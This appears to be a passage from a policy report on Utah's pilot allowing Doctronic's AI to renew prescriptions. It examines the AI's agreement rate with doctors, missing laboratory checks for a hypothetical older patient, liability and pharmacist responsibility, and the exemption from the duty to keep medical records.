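Origo also reports early results in which the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5 of every 100 requests (0.72 × 0.09). If that rate continued into the final phase, at least nine in ten of those renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review. Some of the disagreements may be trivial. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the reported disagreements as no more than minor-to-moderate risk and recorded no serious safety incidents.

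The pilot excludes controlled substances, so it could not renew the resident's zolpidem, but duloxetine is on its list of about 190 drugs. If she lived at home in Utah and asked to renew her duloxetine, the software would check a national prescription database, which doesn't reliably include blood results. If she didn't know about this week's creatinine result, the software might assess her request without it.

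The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recognises that such results matter most for long-term medicines. It still recommends encouraging access to the full record rather than requiring it, partly because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning doesn't work well for an older person with failing kidneys. The memorandum proposes current laboratory results for the anticoagulants on the list and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone, but no such check for duloxetine.

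If a prescription renewal harms a patient, the agreement preserves all of the patient's legal remedies against Doctronic. The state gives up licensing enforcement over the software's renewals and against a clinician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. That clinician could therefore keep their licence but still be sued.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, disclaimed any liability for malpractice, denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and removing the other two protections for renewals under the pilot. The company has said it carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI and holds it to a doctor's legal standard. It is unknown whether a court would hold the AI to that standard. Michelle Mello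 told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

The pharmacist's position is also unsettled. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a doctor. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Quarles asks how a pharmacist's usual responsibility to question a doubtful prescription applies when software made the decision. In the final phase, the pharmacist may be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug.

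The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah announced three more clinical pilots on October 5, 2026, including refills by August AI and first-time acne prescriptions by Nolla Health. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the pilot agreements don't protect against lawsuits or change the professional standard of care. Nolla Health must reach 95% agreement with its doctors before it can move to lighter review. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that threshold, although the two tasks differ.

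Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review, which would supply much of the record described above. But the agreement exempts Doctronic's software from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and give the patient access to them. If the resident were harmed after a renewal, the evidence she needed might exist only on Doctronic's servers.
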